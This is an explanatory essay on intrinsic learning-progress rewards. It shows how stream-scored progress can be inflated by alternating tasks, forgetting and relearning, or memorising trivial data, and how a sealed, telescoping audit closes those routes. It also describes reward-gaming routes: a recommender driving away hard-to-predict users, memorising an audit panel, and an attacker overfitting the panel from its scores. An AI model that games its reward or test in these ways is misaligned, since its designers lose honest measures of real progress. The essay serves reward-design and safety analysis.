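### A fresh sample from the same stream

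Self prediction gain and LPM are both still forms of stream-scored progress, because self prediction gain takes its fresh sample from the task the agent chose, and LPM takes its new observation from wherever the agent decided to go.

Testing the weather model on new desert records would still give it an average reward of 0.110, because it had become better at forecasting deserts. No number of these records would show that its forecasts for the world as a whole had become worse. Similarly, an LPM agent that stays in one room is rewarded whenever its error there falls, and loses no reward if its predictions for other rooms get worse.

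## How can an agent earn progress from easy data without getting better?

An agent can do this by repeatedly switching to data its model is currently bad at, because it earns a reward each time the model improves there. The total reward has no upper limit if the model forgets old material while learning new material, or if new material never runs out.

None of this depends on noise, so assume for now that the system measures every loss exactly, as an average over the whole chosen distribution. This assumption removes the false progress from coin tosses.

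### The reward for switching

Over T steps, the agent's total stream-scored progress is the sum, from t = 1 to T, of

L(θ_{t−1}, P_t) − L(θ_t, P_t)

The regrouping below does not come from any of the papers discussed here, but it only changes the order of the terms. Set aside the very first loss and the very last one, then pair up the rest so that both losses in a pair belong to the same model:

total = L(θ_0, P_1) − L(θ_T, P_T) + sum from t = 1 to T−1 of [L(θ_t, P_{t+1}) − L(θ_t, P_t)]

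The first loss minus the last loss can never be more than the first loss, because log-loss is never negative. The remaining sum is what the agent earns by switching data. Each term is a model's loss on the data it is about to train on minus the same model's loss on the data it has just trained on. The model learns nothing between the two measurements, but the term is positive whenever its loss is higher on the new data, as it often will be right after training on the old data.

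If the agent never switches, every term in the sum is zero and the total reward is the fall in loss on a single distribution. If it keeps switching, the sum can grow with every switch, and the formula sets no upper bound on it.

Oudeyer and colleagues found a different fault in some early progress rewards, which a robot could earn by moving to something more predictable. Stream-scored progress prevents this by comparing the two models on the same data, but it rewards the agent for moving to something it is bad at and can quickly improve on.

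### Forgetting and relearning

Suppose an agent can practise two tasks, A and B, and learning one overwrites the other. The model's loss on a task is 0.2 right after practice and 1.0 once the model has forgotten it. The agent has just practised B and now alternates between the two, starting with A.

| Step | Trains on | Loss on A | Loss on B | Mean loss | Reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
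| Start | – | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | – |
| 1 | A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 80 |

After 100 steps, the agent has earned 80 in progress reward, but the model is the same as at the start. In the regrouped formula, the first loss minus the last gives 0.8, and the 99 switches give the other 79.2.

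The reward here is signed, but that doesn't prevent the problem, because at step 1 the system scores A while the agent gets worse at B. When the agent returns to B, it can earn reward by recovering what it lost. Schmidhuber's 2008 agent is less vulnerable because it tests both compressors on everything it has observed, so its losses on B would count against its gains on A.

The weather model would behave in much the same way, because it uses a single estimate of the chance of rain for every place. Suppose records from a rainforest, where it rains on 90% of days, push its estimate up to 70%, and desert records pull it back down to 30%. Each switch then earns 0.678 nats of progress. On the worldwide audit, the model's loss alternates between 0.865 and 0.696, both worse than its starting loss of 0.673.

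An agent can benefit without learning to alternate. If it picked A or B by tossing a coin, it would switch on about half of its steps and earn about 40 over the 100 steps. Reinforcement learning can then make the problem worse. Suppose there is also a task C that doesn't interfere with A or B, and that practicing C would lower its loss by 0.01 per step. Only C offers lasting improvement, but an agent that has discovered alternation earns 80 times as much per step by ignoring C.

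Remembering both tasks would also reduce the agent's reward. If the model kept its loss at 0.2 on both, which is presumably what the designer wants, the agent would no longer earn anything by switching between them.

Neural networks do forget like this, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment close to the example. The researchers trained an agent on a MiniGrid task called SimpleCrossing until it succeeded 80% of the time. They then trained it on an empty grid until its success rate on SimpleCrossing fell to 10% or less, and repeated the cycle. The agent forgot and relearned the task every time, so a reward for gains in success rate would have given it about 0.7 each time it relearned.

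In six of the training runs, the agent took longer to forget SimpleCrossing as training went on, so it would have earned reward more and more slowly. In others, the cycle stayed regular. The researchers decided when to switch, so the experiment shows that the opportunity exists in a real network, but not that an agent would find it.

Something closer to that happened in Minecraft with the curriculum described in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), which chose items for an agent to practise collecting according to how fast its success rate was rising. When the curriculum assigned saplings more often, the agent spent more time on the surface and got better at collecting other surface items too, so the curriculum assigned more of those. Meanwhile, the agent forgot how to find things underground. Its success on different groups of items rose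 and fell in cycles. This curriculum ignored falls in success, so its flaw was partly that of a clipped reward. A version that also responded to falls returned to underground items as soon as the agent began to forget how to find them, and the cycles stopped. This version had to keep measuring success on tasks the agent wasn't practising, which stream scoring never does.

How much a model forgets depends on how far apart the best parameters for its tasks are. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses this to explain why accuracy on easy maths problems drops after training moves on to hard ones. The drop occurs partly because the model starts using methods suited to hard problems on the easy ones. The paper proposes penalising large changes to the model's parameters, and proves in a simplified setting that this reduces forgetting.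 The penalty would also reduce the reward for relearning, but it does not address an agent that can always find something new.

### An endless supply of easy lessons

An agent walks down an endless corridor of lights. Each light is permanently on or permanently off, and the earlier lights don't help predict the next one. The model gives every new light a 50% chance of being on, then applies the earlier counting rule. One look raises the probability of the light's actual state from 1/2 to 2/3, which reduces the loss on that light from 0.693 to 0.405 and earns the agent 0.288. A second look at the same light would earn only 0.118, so the agent earns more by moving on to a new light.

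A thousand looks at a thousand lights earn about 288 nats. A thousand looks at one light earn less than 0.693.

The model forgets nothing in this example, and each reward is for a real improvement, but the facts it learns aren't worth much. If the sealed audit consists of weather records, the agent's audit progress is zero. Even if the audit were a million of these lights, learning about a thousand of them would lower the average loss by only 0.0003.

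The lights have to be unrelated for this to work. If they followed a rule, the model could learn it, and new lights would stop bringing in reward. The best material for the agent is therefore easy to learn one piece at a time but impossible to generalise from, such as a telephone directory. Memorising seven random digits is worth up to 16.1 nats, and the directory has many more numbers to memorise.

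An agent can also earn progress this way from noise, by memorising a single frozen frame of static. Constantly changing static offers no progress on a fresh sample, but memorising one frozen frame on the earlier 84 by 84 screen can earn up to 4,891 nats. Testing the model on a fresh look doesn't prevent this, because every look shows the same picture. If the agent can press a button to bring up another frozen frame, it can repeat the process each time it finishes memorising one.

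A common refinement, dividing each gain by the time it takes to process the sample, may make trivial data even more attractive. Graves and colleagues do this because they want the network to learn as fast as possible, and in their experiments they used the length of the longest input sequence as the time. The rule is sensible when all the tasks matter, but under it a light that yields 0.288 nats from an input of length 1 earns almost three times as much reward as a long problem that yields 2 nats from an input of length 20.

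If the set of tasks is fixed and the model never gets worse at one task while learning another, total stream-scored progress cannot exceed the sum of the starting losses on all the tasks. Unlimited leakage therefore requires either forgetting or an unlimited supply of new material. An agent with a finite network in a large world is likely to forget some of what it learns and to keep finding new material.

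### A proof with two numbers

Mittal and Gupta prove that stream-scored progress can be positive at every step while the audit loss ends up no lower than it began. In their proof, a model makes linear predictions using two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. The audit loss depends only on *a*, and the loss on the agent's stream depends only on *b*. A policy that improves *b* at every step while worsening *a* therefore earns positive progress throughout, even though its audit loss rises.

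Suppose the audit loss is a² and the stream loss is b², where a and b both start at 1. Each step halves b and adds 0.1 to a. After three steps, the stream loss has fallen from 1 to 0.016, so the agent has earned 0.984 in progress reward, while the audit loss has risen from 1 to 1.69. If the policy left a unchanged instead, the audit loss would stay at 1, and the agent would still earn 0.984 without getting better.

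In this example, the agent can earn at most 1 in total, because b² starts at 1 and cannot go below zero, so the proof does not show that the reward can grow without limit. For unlimited reward, the stream itself has to change. Suppose the agent can choose between data for which the right value of b is +1 and data for which it is −1, the loss is the squared distance from the right value, and each update moves b all the way to that value. Each switch earns 2² = 4, so a hundred switches earn 400, without any change in a.

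### The grid-puzzle experiment

Mittal and Gupta also compared the two scores on a neural network during training. They used ARC-TGI, a program that generates puzzles in the style of ARC. In these puzzles, the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Each family of puzzles has its own rule, and the program can generate unlimited new examples of it, so the network can practise the rule instead of memorising one puzzle.

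The experiment used 24 learnable families and 8 families of uniformly random noise. Grids were padded to 30 by 30 cells, and training ran for 5,000 steps with each of 20 random seeds. The loss was log-loss with any probability below 1% counted as 1%, which caps it at about 4.6. The audit held 512 examples from each family.

Stream-scored progress was between 29.0 and 30.0, while audit progress was between 0.72 and 0.74, about a fortieth as much. The loss cannot exceed 4.6, so no model could make more than 4.6 of progress on any fixed set of data. If the stream score used the same capped loss, the regrouped formula implies that at least 24 of the 29 came from switching.

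These figures are for two settings of a parameter k, 0 and 0.5. At k = 1, the strongest setting, audit progress was slightly negative, so the network ended up a little worse than it began. The paper doesn't define k and describes the comparison only as run under "increasing stream bias", so k = 0 presumably means nothing was pushing the stream towards data that inflates the score.

If so, the fortyfold gap existed before anyone introduced a bias, and it hardly changed at k = 0.5. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that the score overstates progress, as it does for an agent that chooses between A and B by coin toss and still earns 40. It is much weaker evidence that agents deliberately select data to inflate the score. Only the result at k = 1 suggests that the choice of data harmed the network.

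Much of the factor of forty may reflect the number of families. Suppose a network lowers its loss by 0.7 on each of 32 families, one after another, and forgets nothing. Stream-scored progress is the sum of these gains, 22.4, while an audit that averages over the families gives 0.7. The ratio is 32, even though the network has learned everything it was supposed to and the agent has exploited nothing.

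Forgetting could explain why the measured ratio is higher than 32. So could testing the network on the batch it has just trained on, which produces false progress, since the paper doesn't specify whether the stream score used fresh samples. Transfer between families would lower the ratio, because practice on one family would then reduce the audit loss on several. Forty isn't a general measure of how far an agent can inflate its reward, since the ratio would probably have been larger with more families.

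Mittal and Gupta argue that a bandit algorithm rewarded for progress on its own stream will efficiently learn to exploit the flaw. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Their comparison of rewards on these puzzles included prediction error, RND and ICM, but not stream-scored progress. We therefore don't know how much worse a network would become if its agent were trying to maximise this score. The paper is a preprint from June 2026, and its figures come from a single kind of puzzle.

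### Learners that change their own inputs

Earlier work had already raised the worry that a learner might improve its score by changing its data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Its main example is a news recommender that has to predict what its users will click on. The recommender can improve its score by getting better at predicting or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

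An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, and it is revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. Whether an incentive is revealed depends on the training algorithm as well as the score.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next round. This bad prediction raises the expected squared error on the first number from 1 to at least 1.25, but it also removes all the variance of the other number on the next round. It therefore lowers the total expected error if that variance is more than about 0.25.

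Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error and ignores the next round. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to make the bad prediction got easier data and better scores, so the procedure copied them. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the loss function had not changed.

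In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left. The researchers built the simulation so that some shift would happen under any algorithm. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more shift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

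One remedy, called context swapping, moves learners between parallel copies of the environment, so that when a learner makes its data easier, another learner gets the benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced the bad behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, with some exceptions in small populations. It did not work well in the news simulation.

In these terms, the grid-puzzle experiment shows that the incentive for stream leakage is present. The incentive is also more likely than usual to be revealed in an agent with a progress reward, because the designer has deliberately trained the agent to choose its data. The agent can follow this incentive just by choosing what to look at next, without changing anyone's behaviour.

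### The dark room

The recommender is rewarded for low error, so it does best by making its data easy and keeping it easy. The extreme case is the dark-room problem, an objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to minimise surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that a creature that really wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room forever.

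Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of the creature's states on their own, H[S], from their entropy given its model of the world, H[S|m]. An animal whose model includes being fed and watered would be very surprised to starve in the dark. Its expectations may come from natural selection or from experience.

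This reply seems reasonable for an animal with firm innate expectations. It helps the designer of a learning program less, because the program has no such expectations unless the designer supplies them. If the program learns its expectations from experience, a long enough stay in the dark room will teach it to expect darkness.

An agent with a progress reward has no reason to stay in a single dark room, as Schmidhuber noted. But it can keep earning reward by walking back and forth between two dull rooms if it is scored on its own stream and forgets each room while it is in the other.

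## Why does scoring on a sealed distribution block these routes?

If each reward is the drop in loss on one fixed test, the intermediate losses cancel when the rewards are added, leaving only the first and last. The agent's total reward then equals its improvement on the test, whatever data it chose. Mittal and Gupta base their case for audit progress on this identity.

Let E(θ) be the average loss of model θ on the sealed audit Q. The reward at step t is E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t), so the total over T steps is

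total = [E(θ_0) − E(θ_1)] + [E(θ_1) − E(θ_2)] + … + [E(θ_{T−1}) − E(θ_T)]

E(θ_1) appears twice, first with a minus sign and then with a plus sign, so it drops out. The same goes for every later loss up to E(θ_{T−1}), which leaves

total = E(θ_0) − E(θ_T)

The sum telescopes, and the agent's chosen distribution P_t does not appear in the result, so the agent's choices affect the total only through the final model. When progress was scored on the stream, each switch added an extra term equal to the model's loss on the new data minus its loss on the old. Here both losses are measured on Q, so that term is zero.

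The proof works for any way E of scoring a model, not only log-loss, as long as E stays the same throughout, each reward keeps its sign, and the designer scores every update. If the designer scored the weather model after its desert updates but not after its rainforest updates, the agent could earn 0.169 nats per round trip even on the worldwide audit.

### The earlier examples under the new score

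In the coin example, the audit consists of fresh tosses of the same coin. If the first toss is heads, the model's audit loss rises from 0.693 to 0.701, so the agent loses 0.008 of reward. If the next is tails, the model's estimate moves to 0.492 and the agent regains the 0.008. The agent's total reward is always 0.693 minus the model's current audit loss. That loss can't fall below the coin's entropy, which is also 0.693, so the total can't rise above zero.

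If the audit for the two tasks that overwrite each other is half A and half B, the mean loss stays at 0.6 and every reward is zero. If we add task C to the audit with equal weight, practising C earns a third of 0.01 per step, while alternating between A and B still earns nothing. The agent now does better by practising C, which it previously had good reason to ignore.

The weather model loses 0.023 on its first desert update and another 0.169 on its first rainforest update. After that, it alternates between gaining and losing 0.169.

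| What the agent does | Total reward on its own data | Total reward on the sealed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Watches 1,000 coin tosses (fixed step size, prediction gain) | about 125 | about −0.04 |
| Alternates between A and B for 100 steps | 80 | 0 |
| Alternates between desert and rainforest for 101 steps, starting with desert | 67.9 | −0.023 |
| Looks once at each of 1,000 unrelated lights (audit of a million lights) | 288 | 0.0003 |
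| Improves *b* and worsens *a* for three steps | 0.984 | −0.69 |

An agent whose model starts 90% sure of heads can still earn 0.511 when the model learns that the coin is fair. If the model later forgets this, the agent loses that reward, so learning it again brings no extra reward.

### The same sum in reward shaping

Telescoping rewards were used earlier in reward shaping, where a designer adds extra reward to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a well-known failure from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

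Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states with 100 points at the far end. Every move loses the agent 1 point, and every move forward also earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and an agent that repeats this for long enough will earn more than the goal is worth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general remedy: the designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A move back now loses an extra 3 points, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may change the best policy unless we make further assumptions about the task.

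Audit progress has the same structure if we treat the model as the state and −E(θ) as its potential. Some recent training environments for AI agents also use a potential. *Tev* (2026) grades an agent's workspace on a weighted list of checkable results, and the grade falls if the agent destroys completed work. An agent rewarded with the change in this grade gains nothing by deleting finished work and redoing it.

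### Discounting

Most reinforcement learning agents discount future rewards. They multiply a reward that is t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Ng and colleagues allow for this by using γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus for moving from state s to state s′. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the sum:

discounted total over T steps = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

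As T grows, the first term approaches zero and every policy's total approaches −Φ(s_0). This suits a bonus meant to guide the agent without changing its goal. But the bonus would be useless as the agent's only reward, because with Φ = −E every policy would earn E(θ_0), including one that learned nothing.

Audit progress uses the plain difference instead. For an agent that discounts and keeps going indefinitely, rearranging the sum gives

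discounted total = E(θ_0) − (1 − γ) · [E(θ_1) + γE(θ_2) + γ²E(θ_3) + …]

The second part is a weighted average of all the later audit losses, with more weight on the near future. The total therefore can't exceed the starting loss minus the lowest loss the model can reach, so going in circles still can't earn unlimited reward.

However, a discounting agent may accept a lasting loss in exchange for an early gain. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.6 nats that comes 200 steps after a gain of 0.5 counts for only 0.08. The agent prefers this to doing nothing, although its model ends up 0.1 nats worse on the audit. The undiscounted total reward matches this change, but the agent maximises the discounted total.

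Using the discounted formula but adding up the rewards without discounting causes a different problem. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits the formula into the plain difference and a remainder, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). With Φ = −E, the remainder is a small reward at every step, proportional to the model's current loss. At γ = 0.99, an agent whose loss stayed at 0.693 nats would still receive about 0.007 nats per step, or 6.9 nats over a thousand steps.

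### A finite panel

Designers usually can't calculate E exactly, because Q contains far more items than they can test. Instead they draw an audit panel of n items and use the average loss on those items, Ê(θ). Let Δ_n be the uniform deviation, the largest gap between Ê(θ) and E(θ) over all the models the agent could reach.

The measured rewards telescope too, because the panel stays the same throughout:

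measured total = Ê(θ_0) − Ê(θ_T)

At worst, the panel makes the first model look worse than it is by Δ_n and the last model look better than it is by Δ_n:

Ê(θ_0) ≤ E(θ_0) + Δ_n

Ê(θ_T) ≥ E(θ_T) − Δ_n

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured total ≤ true improvement + 2Δ_n

Mittal and Gupta call the 2Δ_n a false-positive budget. It doesn't grow with the number of steps, because the losses in the middle cancel, along with their errors, when the rewards are summed. If each measured loss could be off by 0.01, the total reward could be too high by at most 0.02. Without the cancellation, an error of 0.02 in each reward could add up to 100 nats over 5,000 steps.

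### How large the excess can be

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent samples is likely to stray from the true average. For a single model chosen before the designer draws the panel, with losses between 0 and R, it gives

probability that |Ê − E| exceeds ε ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²/R²)

That isn't enough here, because the agent's last model depends on its rewards, which depend on the panel. The agent could end up with a model that happens to do well on those particular n items. The panel therefore has to be accurate for all N reachable models at once. The chance that it is off by more than ε for at least one of them is at most N times the chance for one. Setting this to δ, the risk of error the designer will accept, and solving for ε gives a value that Δ_n exceeds with probability at most δ:

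Δ_n = R · √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

In the grid-puzzle experiment, the loss cap is 4.605. If there are N = 1,000 reachable models and the designer wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), then ln(2N/δ) is ln 40,000, or about 10.6. With 512 items, Δ_n is 4.605 × √(10.6/1,024) = 0.468, so the measured total could be too high by up to 2Δ_n, or 0.94 nats. With 16,384 items, the excess is at most 0.17 nats.

| Reachable models | Largest excess, n = 512 | Largest excess, n = 16,384 |
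|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.20 | 0.21 |

The experiment's audit had 16,384 items across its 32 families. If the agent could reach only a thousand models, a measured improvement of 0.73 on a panel of that size would imply a true improvement of at least 0.56. On a panel of 512 items, the same measurement would be compatible with no true improvement.

Halving the excess takes a panel with four times as many items. Mittal and Gupta checked this by comparing panels of different sizes with a larger fresh sample. For a panel of n items, the deviation fell in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the predicted n^−0.5.

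A thousand models is very few for machine learning. When models have continuous parameters, N must count groups of models with nearly the same losses, and for linear models ln N grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. For a large neural network, the formula can give an excess greater than the loss cap, and it then guarantees nothing.

### The entropy floor as a limit on reward

Telescoping also makes it possible to put a ceiling on the total before training starts. The final audit loss can't be lower than the entropy of the audit data, H, so

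total ≤ E(θ_0) − H

Suppose every grid cell in the audit is equally likely to be any of ten colours, so the entropy is ln 10, or 2.303 nats per cell. A model that starts with a loss of 3.0 can earn at most 0.70, however long it trains. It earns that by learning that all ten colours are equally likely.

In most audits, the model has to produce an answer from a given input, as in a grid puzzle. The floor is then the average uncertainty about the answer once the model has seen the input. If a quarter of an audit is ten-colour noise and the input fully determines the answer in the rest, the floor is a quarter of ln 10 (2.303 nats), or 0.576 nats.

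This theorem applies to exact log-loss, but the experiments cap the loss, and a capped loss can average less than the entropy. Suppose a cell is red 0.5% of the time and blue otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.031 nats. A model that assigns red zero probability has an infinite average exact log-loss, but with the loss capped at 4.605 nats, its average is only 0.005 × 4.605, or 0.023 nats. For uniform noise over ten colours, the lowest possible average capped loss is still the entropy, because ignoring a colour that appears 10% of the time raises the average loss.

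A designer therefore can't simply apply both limits to the same loss. Hoeffding's inequality requires a capped loss, because otherwise the loss from a single confident mistake is unbounded, while the entropy-floor theorem requires the exact loss. Telescoping works with either the capped or the exact loss.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Mittal and Gupta wrote part of their argument in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Their Lean proofs cover the following results:

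- the telescoping sum, for any fixed function E
- the limit on total reward when the final loss has a lower bound
- the finite-panel theorem, on the assumption that no reachable model's panel loss is off by more than Δ
- the entropy floor, including the version for audits with inputs

The proofs are short. The one for finite panels uses the assumption about Δ only twice, for the first model and the last. The Lean code includes the formula for Δ_n but doesn't prove that Δ_n stays within that value. Mittal and Gupta rely on the standard, uncontroversial Hoeffding argument for this. Lean also can't check whether a real training system meets the assumptions, such as the agent having no way to alter the audit.

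### Does audit progress help an agent choose its data?

The theorems don't guarantee that an agent with this reward will learn anything. An agent that never changed its model would satisfy all of them and earn a total reward of zero. To test how useful the reward is in practice, Mittal and Gupta trained a network on their mix of grid puzzles and noise. A scheduler chose which family to practise, and they varied only the scheduler's reward.

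The experiment compared audit progress with prediction error, RND, ICM, uniform random choice, and an oracle that was given the identity of the noise families and never picked them. Accuracy is the share of active grid cells the network got right, averaged over 20 random seeds.

| How the scheduler chose | Accuracy on the audit | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.391 | 0% |
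| Audit progress | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform random choice | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| RND | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| ICM | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

The clearest result is that rewarding prediction error failed. The agent spent half of its training on noise, had the lowest accuracy, and did worse than with audit progress on every seed. This is the noisy-TV effect in another setting, and good evidence against using prediction error when some of the available data is random.

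The results give much weaker support to audit progress. Noise made up a quarter of the families, so a scheduler that ignored its reward would have spent 25% of its training on noise. Audit progress reduced that by only about 3 percentage points, or roughly 155 of the 5,000 steps. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that its lead in accuracy is narrow and say that its robust advantage is how little it trains on noise, but ICM trained on noise even less. ICM was still well below random choice in accuracy, perhaps because it neglected some of the learnable families.

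Audit progress beat random choice by 0.011, and the paper reports random choice at 0.376 ± 0.005. Avoiding noise alone could add little to that lead, since even the oracle beat random choice by only 0.015. Audit progress gained most of that 0.015 while still spending over a fifth of its training on noise, so it may have chosen well among the learnable families.

A weak signal might explain why the scheduler didn't avoid noise more. In the comparison with stream-scored progress, audit loss fell by about 0.73 over 5,000 steps, an average of 0.00015 per step. The scheduler would have had to tell families apart by differences of about that size. Some of its early practice on noise may also have been useful, because a network can lower its audit loss by learning that the noise is uniform.

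The audit progress reward and the final accuracy may have come from the same panel. The paper calls both audit measurements, and its summary of the protocol mentions no separate panel for the final test. If they did share a panel, audit progress had an advantage, because it was the only reward that gave the scheduler feedback from the items on which Mittal and Gupta later tested the network.

The advantage was probably small, since the scheduler could only choose among 32 families and the panel was large, but the lead over random choice was small too. For a score between 0 and 1, with 16,384 items and a thousand reachable models, the Hoeffding formula allows a misleading difference of up to 0.036, more than three times that lead. Testing the final networks on a fresh panel would show whether the lead is real.

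## What can still go wrong when the test is sealed?

The agent can still earn reward without improving if the designer ignores rises in the audit loss, if the model can memorise the panel, or if the agent sees too many scores. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't tamper with the test, which security measures have to ensure.

### Ignoring the losses

Suppose a model's audit loss starts at 0.7 and alternates between 0.7 and 0.5. After 100 steps, the loss has fallen by 0.2 fifty times and risen by 0.2 fifty times, so it is back at 0.7.

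| How the designer treats a rise in loss | Total reward after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Charges it in full (signed progress) | 0 |
| Ignores it (clipped progress) | 10 |
| Rewards it as much as a fall (absolute progress) | 20 |

Reducing the penalty for a rise even slightly stops the signed rewards from cancelling. If the designer penalized rises at only 90% of their size, the agent would earn 1 over the 100 steps and could earn more by continuing.

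Mittal and Gupta cycled a model between states and totaled its signed and clipped rewards. The signed total was −0.072, so the model ended slightly worse than it began, but the clipped total, which ignores losses, was 1.417. The difference between the two totals is always the sum of the ignored losses, here about 1.49 nats. An absolute reward would have totaled about 2.91. The experimenters imposed the cycle themselves, so this confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that an agent would learn to cycle on its own. The Minecraft curriculum that ignored falls in success is better evidence of that, because it went round in cycles as a result.

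Clipping also brings back the noisy-TV problem. In the earlier coin example, the model's audit loss drifts up and down with the latest tosses, and a clipped reward counts every fall but ignores the rises. At a step size of 0.5, the agent would earn a little over 10 nats per thousand tosses, even if the audit loss were measured perfectly.

### Rewarding change in either direction

Some researchers prefer absolute progress because it draws a learner back to skills it is losing. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a point, push a cube, place a cube at a target and stack two cubes. The agent spends a tenth of its episodes testing itself on random tasks, and it tracks how its success rate on each task is changing. With N tasks, it picks task i with probability

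ε/N + (1 − ε) · |change on task i| / (sum of |changes| over all tasks)

where ε is the share of random choices. Suppose ε is 0.2, success at pushing has dropped by 30 percentage points, success at placing has risen by 10, and the other two tasks are stable. The agent then practises pushing 65% of the time, placing 25%, and the others 5% each. If it ignored falls, it would practise pushing only 5% of the time, just as it was forgetting how to push.

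Colas and colleagues shifted the arm's reading of one cube's position partway through training. Agents that used absolute progress took 43,000 episodes to regain 95% of their earlier performance, while agents that picked tasks at random took 78,000. This is good evidence that tracking changes in success helps a learner recover, but the experiment had no version that used signed progress, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the absolute value.

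In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue more generally that an agent should explore tasks that become less predictable, because rising error may mean that the task has changed or that the agent is forgetting it. They were replying to a review that defined learning progress as a fall in prediction error, which implies that an agent should avoid such tasks. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% a few trials after the task changed, then slowly returned to 5%, and another in which infants explored objects more after the objects had surprised them.

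Both findings fit absolute progress, but they fit a simple attraction to surprise equally well. A third study that Chartouny and colleagues cite is more relevant because it compared absolute and signed progress directly. Absolute progress explained people's behaviour and pupil size on an arithmetic task significantly better. Chartouny and colleagues say that no formula for learning progress is canonical and that more experiments should compare the different formulas.

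All of this concerns what a learner should practise next, not what its reward should be. The robot arm's policy earns 0 when it reaches its goal and −1 when it doesn't, so it gains nothing by forgetting. Absolute progress enters only through a fixed formula for picking tasks, which doesn't learn to seek out large changes. If a learning algorithm were maximising absolute progress, it would be rewarded as much for forgetting a skill as for acquiring one, because its total reward would add up the sizes of all changes in the loss, regardless of where the loss ended up.

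Absolute values also stop measurement noise from cancelling. Suppose an agent's success rate on a task is steady at 50%, and it estimates the change by comparing two batches of 50 attempts. The signed difference averages zero, but the absolute difference averages about 8 percentage points. The agent therefore practises this task as much as one where it is improving by 8 points.

A designer can use absolute progress on each skill to guide practice and signed progress on the audit as the reward, as long as a fixed rule sets the practice schedule. In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, the scheduler was a bandit algorithm built to maximise whatever number it received, so it had to be given signed progress.

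### Memorising the panel

Mittal and Gupta also trained a model directly on a panel of 24 items. Its loss fell by 2.39 nats on those items but rose by 1.50 nats on fresh ones. An agent rewarded for reducing loss on that panel would have received a reward of 2.39 even though the model got worse.

Memorising the panel can make a model worse on fresh items. Suppose each item asks for the colour of one cell, and the colour is one of ten at random. A model that gives every colour 10% has a loss of 2.303. It then memorises the panel and learns to give 90% to a single colour each time. That colour is always right on the panel, so the loss there falls to 0.105. On fresh items it is right only one time in ten, and the confident mistakes raise the average loss to 4.06. The apparent progress is 2.20, but the true progress is −1.76.

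The finite-panel theorem still holds in such a case, but it guarantees very little when Δ_n is this large. Mittal and Gupta measured an excess of about 3.88 nats. With 24 items and the loss cap of 4.605, the Hoeffding formula allows an excess that large even if the agent can reach only 125 models, and a neural network can reach vastly more.

Training on the panel breaks the seal, of course. But an agent can also learn about the items indirectly, from the scores.

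### Learning the panel from its scores

In another of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, an attacker saw only the scores from a panel of 200 items. After 8,000 queries, its measured progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24 nats on average. The attacker passed the paper's threshold for a successful attack, 1.64, with all 20 random seeds.

This kind of overfitting doesn't require bad intentions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common routine on random data. Each of 20,000 items had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst used half of the items for training and the other half for testing. It looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half and kept those whose correlation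 had the same sign in the test half. It then built a classifier that predicted each label by a vote of the 500 best attributes, and this classifier scored over 63% on the test half.

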